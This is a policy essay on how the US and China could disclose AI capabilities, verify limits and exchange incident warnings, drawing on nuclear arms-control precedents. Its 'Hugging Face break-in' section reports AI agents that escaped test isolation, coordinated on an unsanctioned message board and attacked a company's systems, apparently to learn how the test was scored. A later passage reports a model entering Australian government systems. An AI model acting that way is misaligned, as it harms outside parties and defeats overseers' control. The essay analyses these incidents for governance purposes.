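AI company staff have been willing to disagree with their employers in public. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report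 Leader Resigns* from Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

The resignations and the letter are weak evidence of the rate of leaks, because these people shared opinions rather than classified terms, and someone who will sign a letter may not be willing to risk prosecution. They do show that many employees care about the pace of AI and will speak up. Staff who wanted a slower pace might protect a secret limit at first, then reveal it if they thought their company was breaking it. Staff who opposed the limit could reveal it to stir up resistance.

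Even without a leak, investors might work out that something had changed. Large listed developers such as Alphabet and Microsoft have to tell shareholders about important risks to their business. American securities rules keep classified information out of company filings, but executives who advertised plans for larger models after secretly agreeing not to train them could still be accused of fraud. Customers would also notice if a company that had released a stronger model every few months suddenly stopped. If the leading American and Chinese developers stalled at about the same level, analysts would look for an explanation.

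A company could reduce the number of insiders by presenting the limit as its own safety policy and telling only a few executives about the agreement with the other government. Engineers would still know the rule, which would prevent many accidental violations. But companies often revise their policies, and a manager who approved a small exception would not know that it broke the agreement.

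## How could rivals disclose AI capabilities without publishing them?

A limit on frontier AI, whether secret or public, only makes sense if each government can learn something about the other's models. Disclosing what a model can do may reassure a rival, but may also show the rival what to copy, steal or attack. Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and sometimes solved it by letting the other side see just enough to check a promise while the public saw much less.

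### Why inspections can reveal too much

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, although both sides could save money by doing so. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse because inspectors would see too much. A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully explain the refusals, they argue, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

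In their model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. A deal requires a high enough chance of catching secret arming to deter it, but monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

For example, suppose that a deal saves 10 points, and the monitoring state offers all of them to the other state as a reward for compliance. Secret arming uses up 1 point and has a 20% chance of success, which would be worth 40. Before counting the lost reward, the expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 40 − 1, or 7 points. The cheater loses the reward if arming succeeds, because everyone can then see it, or if it fails and the monitors notice, which happens with probability p. The expected loss is therefore 10 × (0.2 + 0.8p), which reaches 7 when p is 62.5%. If the monitors' government would be tempted to exploit what they saw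 once their access allowed 80% detection, any level between 62.5% and 80% would work, but if the temptation began at 50%, no level would.

In the model, exploiting the information can mean sanctions or an arms build-up as well as war. AsiaOne reported that three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. If Beijing declared where its developers got their computing power so that Washington could verify a cap, American officials would also learn which supplies to cut off.

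Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit the theory well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft, because checking aircraft factories would have required inspectors. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction after the mid-1990s but obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces, where inspectors could have learned how his bodyguards protected him. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off, but this is hard to be sure of because removing Saddam was itself an American aim.

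The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled for narrower inspections, and American engineers devised a sensor for one factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

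The trade-off is likely to be severe for AI. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worst when the restricted activity resembles civilian work and takes place alongside other secrets. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. An inspector who could determine this might also see the company's code.

### Giving the information to a third party

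Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the monitoring and report only whether each state complied. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study what makes states willing to give such a body sensitive information. They describe how the United States learned in 1978 that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme but did not publicise the evidence. Disclosure could have helped other states stop Pakistan, but it would also have shown the programme's managers how American intelligence had found out. Companies' secrets create the same difficulty. When Brazil accused Canada of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry in 1998, the Canadian government held back much of the information that could have helped clear it.

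Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international organisation should use the sensitive information it receives without passing it on. They tested this argument on nuclear intelligence. As the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) became better at protecting intelligence, its member states shared more of it and undeclared nuclear facilities became less common. The agency also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, so better secrecy may not be the only cause.

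Confidentiality gives power to whoever supplies the information. The United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country does, and the agency has scrutinised Iran more closely than Pakistan, an American ally. China could reasonably fear that an AI agency would depend on American intelligence too. No international body has powers over AI comparable to the IAEA's, so for now any confidential disclosure would have to go directly from one government to the other.

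### What could each side disclose?

Testing methods are the least sensitive information to share. Neither government gains much by hiding a good way to check whether a model can escape a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) or behaves differently when it recognises a test. Each is safer if the other's developers test well. The test questions need more protection, because questions about making a virus could help someone make one, and a developer who had the questions could train a model to pass. Scientists could therefore discuss methods in Track II meetings or in print, and officials could keep hazardous questions for closed sessions.

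Bessent's November 2026 plan to compare testing methods would be an exchange of this kind. According to The Straits Times, he expected it to also cover practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command." No public account shows that the exchange has begun.

American specialists had recommended a similarly modest start. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding limits. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubted that arms control was a suitable framework, partly because governments lack the data they would need. This lack of data is a good reason to begin with testing methods, since the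 two countries can't compare results until they measure the same things.

Whether a model has crossed an agreed threshold, such as the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, is more sensitive. A yes or no reveals much less than a score, but thieves who learned of a yes would know which model is worth stealing. Keeping the answer secret therefore protects the developer and spares the other government public pressure to catch up. Confidential reports through a front channel would suit these disclosures best, because the public would know that the governments were exchanging reports but would not see them.

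Publicity could also weaken an agreement that forbade developers to cross the threshold. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations often undermines a norm, because it shows how common violations are and makes other states feel more threatened. They studied nuclear proliferation, where a weapons programme could plausibly stay secret if the governments that knew about it kept quiet. But customers may discover an AI model's dangerous ability within days of its release, and a government that had kept quiet would then look complicit.

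Test scores show how far ahead or behind a country is. A government with weak models gains if its rival overestimates them, and one with strong models may want to surprise its rival, so either may want to keep its scores secret. Scores for released models might as well be public, because outsiders can test those models themselves. For models still in development, specialists could compare scores in a closed session, perhaps giving ranges instead of exact figures.

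Unreleased models are harder to disclose because the rival may not know they exist. The leading country gains most from keeping them secret, since news of a much stronger model could prompt the rival to steal it or start a crash programme. But a limit on training would achieve little if it didn't cover models that companies use only internally. A few specialists with security clearance on each side could handle this information. A back-channel would be justified only if merely acknowledging that the specialists had met would reveal that the model exists.

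Neither government has a good reason to disclose the techniques that make models more capable, because they would directly help a rival and a cap on computing power can work without them. Suspicion about copying is already high. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China called the charge groundless. Developers could, however, simply publish techniques for making models safer.

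This order is only a rough guide, since a single set of biology questions can be more dangerous to share than a training method. Companies already publish a lot. American developers release system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons.

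Chinese companies tend to disclose different things from American ones. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it published the weights and explained the training method, which American companies usually keep secret, but said little about dangerous abilities. It added safety tests to the version of its R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* that September. Chinese developers also have to give regulators a safety assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, but they rarely publish the full assessment.

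| Disclosure | Usual American practice | Usual Chinese practice | Channel that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | Published, often without the questions | Published less often, partly by research institutes | Public or Track II; closed talks for hazardous questions |
| Whether a model crossed a threshold | Some companies announce it | Rarely announced | Confidential reports through a front channel |
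| Test scores | Published for released models | Published for general ability, less often for dangerous abilities | Public after release, closed talks before |
| Unreleased models | Mostly secret | Mostly secret | A few cleared specialists |
| Training techniques | Mostly secret | Often published with the weights | None, except for safety techniques |

The United States can learn what Chinese open-weight models can do by testing them, without any negotiation. In September 2025 the American government's AI testing centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Chinese officials can question a closed American model through its public interface, but they can't examine its weights or remove its safeguards to see what it could do without them. China therefore has more to gain than the United States from an exchange about released models, while the United States would gain most from learning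 about Chinese models whose weights are not public.

### Two precedents from nuclear arms control

The Standing Consultative Commission is the closest precedent for confidential reports under a public agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union created it in December 1972 to handle questions about the SALT agreements. Delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and the commission's rules kept the proceedings private unless both sides agreed to publish them. Each government could therefore question the other's compliance with the published agreements without accusing it in public.

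The commission settled several disputes in its early years. American intelligence had noticed the Soviet Union operating an air-defence radar during missile tests, possibly to develop a forbidden anti-missile system. American officials raised this in the commission in 1975, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos were blocking its satellites' view. The Americans said the shelters protected construction work from the weather, but later made them smaller.

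Confidential talks could not settle a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. The Americans did not believe them and publicly accused them of a violation in January 1984, but the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. An AI commission would also start with less evidence, because most of the questions raised in Geneva came from satellite observations, and satellites cannot observe a training run.

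In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tried out a measurement before relying on it. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because officials doubted that distant seismometers could measure explosions accurately enough. They preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it, which showed the size of the explosion. But instruments so close to a weapon might also pick up clues to its design, so the two countries had to agree on equipment that would screen out other signals.

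In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two governments announced the experiment but kept much of the data to themselves. In 1990 they signed new verification rules for a nuclear testing treaty, which took effect that December. Track II work had helped prepare for this cooperation in 1986, when an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site.

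Two AI testing institutes could copy the 1988 approach by running each other's tests on one openly available Chinese model and one older American model. They would learn whether their methods gave the same results before either government had to reveal anything about a new system. The comparison with 1988 is imperfect because an explosion has a definite size, while a model's measured ability depends on how skilfully the testers question it and whether it recognises the test.

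### Checking a claim without seeing the model

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for ways to check rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, without exposing models, data or code. Inspectors would need to confirm that the computing work a developer declares is what its chips really did, and that nobody is using other chips in secret. The study describes six largely independent ways to do this:

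1. Security features inside AI chips log what the chips do.
2. Devices on the cables between chips check whether the data passing through fits the declared work.
3. Sensors measure signs of activity such as power use, while secured computers repeat samples of the declared work to see whether the results match.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
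6. Intelligence agencies collect their own evidence.

Like the missile sensor of 1987, the first three methods could show the other side whether a developer had kept to the rule without revealing how it built the model. But Baker and colleagues expect that developers could evade them until engineers solve several hard problems. The last three are ready sooner, but depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. None of the six can show that the rule itself is sensible, since a model might stay below a computing cap and still be dangerous.

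Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace verification technology that isn't ready. But more access worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement made soon would probably have to accept more intrusive checks, or set limits so loose that occasional cheating would not matter much.

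The proposals also differ on who should see the results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a technical body that would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This makes the plan easier to accept in one respect, because neither government would have to trust the body's judgement. But it would not protect their secrets from each other, since each would receive the other's declarations and inspection results in full. A body that reported only whether each side was complying would protect secrets better, but both governments would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other had not infiltrated it.

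### Could disclosure speed up the race?

A developer who learns that a rival is close behind may cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level.

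Suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and there is no risk. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%. If each knows both capabilities, it is 42%. In that case, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without letting the other team overtake it by taking a bigger risk. If the teams were less hostile, and each valued the other's safe success at half its own, the risk with full information would fall from 42% to 23%.

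Governments know roughly what their own companies can do, so the relevant increase in this example is from 33% to 42%. That increase might not happen in reality, because the model assumes that the teams race once, the winner takes everything, and capabilities stay fixed. Most importantly, it assumes that the teams can't use what they learn to agree on a limit and check compliance. The model is therefore a better argument against disclosure alone than against disclosure that supports an agreement.

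In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later relaxed the assumption that a small lead guarantees victory. They found that teams take more risks when they learn they are close together. When teams learn they are far apart, they take fewer, because the leader has room to be careful and the follower has little hope of catching up.

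The public evidence suggests a close race. China Daily cites an October 2026 estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. If the gap is also small for unreleased models, confirming it would add little danger because both governments already believe it. If American companies secretly have a much larger lead, the later model implies that disclosing it could make both sides more careful. But Beijing might respond by spending more, which that model leaves out because it treats capabilities as fixed. Disclosing only whether each side's models had crossed a danger threshold would be safer than revealing the exact size of the gap.

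### What negotiators learn from the talks themselves

Officials can learn about a rival's AI even if neither side formally discloses anything. They notice which experts the rival sends, what those experts ask about and which questions they avoid. During the SALT talks, a Soviet general privately asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet diplomats, which showed the Americans how little Moscow told its own negotiators.

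Former American officials see this as a reason to keep talking. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that dialogue gives Americans "visibility into where China is going", Chow reports. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument is persuasive in Washington but unhelpful for Chinese officials to read, because it describes the danger that Coe and Vaynman think prevents agreements.

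According to Lim and Kok, Beijing opposes measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Bessent gave it grounds for that concern in May. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he doubted there would be any talks if China were leading the race, and that he planned to spread American practices and values to the world. Beijing also has reason to fear that the talks could become a way of spying on its AI industry, though it is not known to have objected on those grounds. A Chinese negotiator could conclude that the Americans wanted to study China's weaknesses and write the rules while the US was still ahead.

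Neither side can stop the other from drawing conclusions, but they can make the exchange more equal. They could agree on a list of questions in advance, bring the same number of specialists and hand over written answers at the same time. They could also begin with facts that each can check for itself, such as the behaviour of released models. A government that lied would then lose some credibility before the talks reached anything secret.

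## Should warnings about AI incidents be confidential or public?

A warning about an AI model that is attacking computer networks may be useless after a few hours, whereas two governments can spend months arranging an exchange of test results. People call such warnings "incident reporting", but they also use the phrase for two less urgent tasks, helping developers learn from each other's failures and telling the public who was responsible.

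An urgent warning from one government to another can stop the rival from mistaking an accident for an attack, or give it time to protect itself. The sender has to write it before anyone fully understands what happened, and it can usually stay confidential because only a few officials need to act on it. Sharing lessons with other developers can take weeks. Their engineers need to know in detail what went wrong, but rarely who did it. Holding people or companies publicly accountable can take months and requires names, because voters, customers and courts have to decide whether a company or an official was careless.

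A single incident report is likely to serve all its readers badly. A company that expects its first message to end up in court will have lawyers check it, which delays the warning. If the report leaves out names, engineers can still learn from it, but a careless company may escape blame. Governments and industries have handled warning, learning and assigning blame separately for nuclear weapons, warships, reactors and aircraft, with mixed results.

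### Warnings between rival governments

During the Cuban missile crisis, the American government needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. The link, known as the "red telephone", was a teleprinter, so each side could write in its own language and translators could work from a text. Operators tested it every hour. The public knew the line existed but not what the leaders wrote on it.

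In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war. A warning about an AI incident might likewise have to explain an event that the rival can see but might misread.

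The 1963 agreement did not specify which events required a message. In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union specified some of them in a published agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Each country had to warn the other if its missile-warning system detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. A government could therefore have to give a warning even when it didn't know who had caused the event.

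The 1971 agreement had no penalties, and each government judged for itself whether an event was serious enough to report. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because they were running a training scenario. Officers discovered the mistake within minutes. After news of the alarm came out, Brezhnev wrote privately to President Carter to complain that there should be no errors in such matters.

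The American and Soviet navies combined public rules with private complaints. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft often harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet destroyers on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 forbade captains to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. The governments published the text, but naval attachés passed on details of incidents confidentially, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. Dangerous encounters became less common, though improving relations in 1972 probably explain some of the drop. The officers, who had their own crews to protect and met in private, continued the reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts stopped.

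Nuclear power had no comparable rule when the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found contamination from outside their plant, and Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. Five months later members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, if radiation from an accident may cross a border at levels that matter for safety, the state where it happened must immediately notify the countries at risk, directly or through the agency. That state must report the time, place, likely cause and expected course of the accident, then provide updates. It may give some of this information in confidence. Each state must also name a contact point.

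The United States and China both belong to the convention, but a member can stay silent about an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility, and no state reported an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so whoever released the material could argue that the duty to report did not apply. An AI incident may be easier to hide because it leaves no radioactive material for neighbouring countries to detect.

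### When nobody answers

American and Chinese leaders have had a direct line since 1998. Yet Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to find a senior official who would speak to him. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, the White House coordinator for Asia policy, said the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

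The reasons for this record are political rather than technical. A Chinese official may have to wait for party leaders to agree on a position before answering, and they often haven't agreed in the first hours of a crisis. Refusing a call can also express anger or put pressure on the caller. Some Chinese strategists object to crisis lines in principle, because they think that making encounters safer encourages American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast.

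A written warning about AI could avoid some of these problems because it doesn't need an immediate reply. A duty officer in Beijing could accept it and alert network defenders before the leadership had decided what to say. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed round the clock and mostly exchange routine notices, such as advance warning of missile launches. When staff use a line regularly, they quickly notice if it stops working, and a frightening message arrives in a format they already know. Washington and Beijing could get similar practice by exchanging test messages and reports of minor incidents.

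A warning channel can also make silence more suspicious. Suppose Beijing detects an attack from an American network and thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington ordered it. Suppose also that American officials would give early warning of 60% of real accidents and would send a false warning to disguise 10% of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, Beijing should lower its estimate to about 7%. If none arrives, it should raise the estimate to about 49%, even though American officials may not have noticed an accident yet. Without the channel, Beijing would have had no reason to change its estimate when it heard nothing. The two governments could reduce this danger by letting either side use the channel to ask questions, as the 1971 agreement did.

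### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports since 1976. Its staff remove the names, publish the lessons and send alerts about urgent hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

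NASA has received more than two million reports. Reporting is voluntary, so researchers can't use the reports to measure how often a mistake happens. It is also hard to tell how much the system has improved safety, because aircraft and training were getting better at the same time. But the system addresses the failure that preceded the TWA crash, when one company had learned something that another needed to know.

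American nuclear operators created a more secretive system after a similar failure. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis–Besse plant in Ohio, and the staff recognised the problem in time. Operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had not learned from that event when a similar valve stuck open in March 1979, and their reactor partly melted. Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants. Chief executives discuss the grades in private, and a poor grade can raise the cost of a plant's insurance. After Chernobyl, operators from East and West founded a worldwide association, and engineers began to review plants across the Cold War divide.

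AI developers would find this harder to copy. Most American nuclear operators in 1979 had local monopolies, so they lost little by helping each other, and an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an honest account of how a model escaped its controls might reveal how the developer trained or tested it. An American company would be particularly reluctant to send that to a Chinese competitor. A neutral body could remove the names and technical secrets first, but the US government might object to an international one. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September agreement that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He might more readily accept a voluntary association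 of companies, like the nuclear one.

### What the September agreement leaves open

Bessent's original proposal for the incident channel covered AI incidents that could threaten national security, but the texts that both governments published in September did not define "incident". In his speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for either nation to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

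Bessent's November version would give each government a clear responsibility, but it would not cover some dangerous events. If American officials detected an AI attack and could not tell whose model carried it out, they would have no duty to warn Beijing. The 1971 agreement covered the equivalent case of unidentified objects on a warning screen. It is also unclear whether a Chinese open-weight model still counts as China's after a criminal in another country has downloaded and modified it.

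None of the public descriptions includes a threshold for giving a warning. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to a summary in EconoTimes, that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One government could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. A threshold based on harm would be easy to apply but would exclude near misses. A threshold based on what the model did, such as breaking out of a test environment and entering someone else's computers, would produce more warnings, including earlier ones for incidents about to become serious.

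Neither government has announced who will staff the channel. The Treasury led the American side of the talks, but it does not defend computer networks or test AI models. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides would need designated contact points, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. He thought this could work without strategic trust, because the governments only have to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that the channel would be easy to achieve but questioned whether anyone would use it effectively. Lim and Kok noticed that the plan gave private companies no role. A government can't warn its rival about an incident if the developer hasn't reported it, so the channel depends on each country's own reporting rules.

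The texts do not require the receiving government to do anything after an alert. It could acknowledge the message and share what it sees on its own networks. It could also agree to wait a few hours before retaliating, though few governments would promise this in writing. The sending government could promise to shut down the model if possible, much as the 1971 agreement required the owner of a nuclear weapon to try to make it harmless.

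Neither side has announced a safeguard against misuse of the information in warnings. A warning about how an AI agent broke into a system may describe a software flaw that the receiving country's spies could use. American officials have reason to worry because Chinese rules have required companies since 2021 to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with China's main intelligence agency. In 2021, Alibaba found a serious flaw in the widely used program Log4j and told the software's maintainers before the ministry, which then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business. China has reason to worry too, because the US government keeps some flaws secret for its own spies. A promise to use warnings only for defence would be almost impossible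 to check. It would be safer to leave the flaw out of the first message and report it directly to the people who can repair it.

The Shenzhen summit did not visibly settle any of this. The Chinese readout and AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview the next day do not mention the channel, and neither government had announced by 5 December that it was working.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test of their hacking ability. In August METR, an independent evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

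China had an interest in the incident because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models on Hugging Face and would have wanted to know whether the intruders had touched those weights. If the agents had also reached a Chinese network, investigators there would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from an American company and might have suspected American intelligence agencies.

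If the incident channel had existed and OpenAI had told Washington within hours, American officials could have told Beijing on the first day that a developer's agents had left a test and attacked a commercial platform, and that the government had not ordered it. They could also have said whether the developer had stopped the agents, whether they knew of any danger to Chinese networks, and when they would write again. They could not yet have explained why the agents acted as they did, which took METR weeks to investigate. Guessing would have been a mistake, because Beijing would be less likely to believe the next warning if Washington had to correct this one.

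Hugging Face needed to be told as quickly as Beijing, and in much more detail. Its staff had to know which systems the agents had entered, what they might have copied and how to recognise the agents. Its users needed to know whether to change passwords or check files. Other developers who ran similar tests could have waited a few days to learn why the isolation had failed, but they should not have had to wait for a court case, since their own agents might have escaped in the same way.

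The public was owed a prompt announcement that AI agents had attacked a company, whether the attack was over and what users should do. Later it was owed an account of the causes from someone other than OpenAI. METR's report partly met this need, because outsiders investigated the incident and published their conclusions, but METR has no power to punish anyone. A reasonable division of the information might have looked like this:

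| Information | Chinese government | Hugging Face | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, and whether it is over | First day | First day | Within a day or two |
| Signs that reveal the intruders | First day, if Chinese networks are at risk | First day | After repairs |
| How the agents got in | After repairs | First day | In outline, after repairs |
| Why the isolation failed | Within weeks | Within weeks | In an independent report |
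| Whether anyone was negligent | Once public | Through lawyers or courts | After an investigation |

The break-in might not have counted as a serious incident under the September agreement, since it killed nobody and did not target China. Reporting it would still have been useful, because the two governments could have tried out the channel on a real case without risking war. If they use the channel only for catastrophes, the official who receives the first message may have no experience with it.

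A country other than China may also need a warning more. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia had the strongest claim to know about the incident, but a channel between Washington and Beijing gives it no right to a warning.

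### Fear of blame

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The lawsuit may lead to better safeguards, but it also gives other developers a reason to be careful about what they write down. If an engineer writes on the first day of an incident that the company should have expected it, opposing lawyers could use that as evidence.

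Governments face a similar problem. AsiaOne reports that the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent publicly referred to "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official deciding whether to warn Washington about a Chinese model would have to consider that an American cabinet secretary might quote the warning on television.

Confidentiality can encourage companies to report incidents. Suppose that admitting an incident costs a company $5 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that being caught hiding it costs $20 million. On average, the company will lose less by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. If a law kept the report out of court and reduced the cost of admission to $1 million, that threshold would fall to 5%. Raising the penalty for hiding an incident to $100 million would have the same effect without secrecy, but very large penalties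 can also give companies a reason not to look for incidents.

Critics of confidential reporting reply that it can protect negligence, and the nuclear industry's history gives them some support. INPO had privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years. The problems continued until March 1987, when the public regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The company's leaders lost their jobs only after the shutdown. People who lived near a plant could not read INPO's reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator refuse to release copies that INPO had given it voluntarily. The court reasoned that the industry might otherwise stop sharing them. That was probably true, but the ruling left neighbours dependent on the regulator to notice when private pressure had failed.

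Lawmakers can bar investigators from using a company's report against it while still letting them prove negligence from computer logs, witnesses and other records. The protection should lapse if the company reported late or left out something important. California's frontier AI law of 2025 has some of these features. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, keeps the reports out of public records and requires the state to publish an anonymised summary each year. However, its definition of a critical safety incident concentrates on those that injure people or reveal a much greater risk of catastrophe, so it may not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

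The United States and China could treat their own warnings in a similar way. They could keep each warning confidential, let legislators with security clearance read it, and publish the number of warnings every year. If that number was zero for a year in which newspapers reported several serious incidents, legislators would know to ask why nobody had used the channel.

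## Which channel suits limits on training, release and military use?

A duty to warn about incidents leaves companies free to build and sell what they like. A limit restricts them, so more people need to know about it and more of them have a reason to resist. How much of a limit two rival governments can keep secret depends mainly on five things. The first is how many people must comply, because they have to know the rule and a secret shared by thousands seldom lasts. The second is whether each government can see the other's violations for itself, which reduces the need for confidential inspections. The third is whether disclosure could reveal a company's methods or a weakness in a country's defences. The fourth is whether the limit needs a new law to bind companies, since Congress debates laws in public. The fifth is urgency, because an urgent limit leaves little time for exploratory talks.

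### Slowing down training

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July 2026, which had over 1,200 signatories, asked for help developing the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary, and noted that senior executives had signed. OpenAI supported the work in a statement reproduced in thezvi's newsletter article *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but expected pacing to be needed only "at some point in the future".

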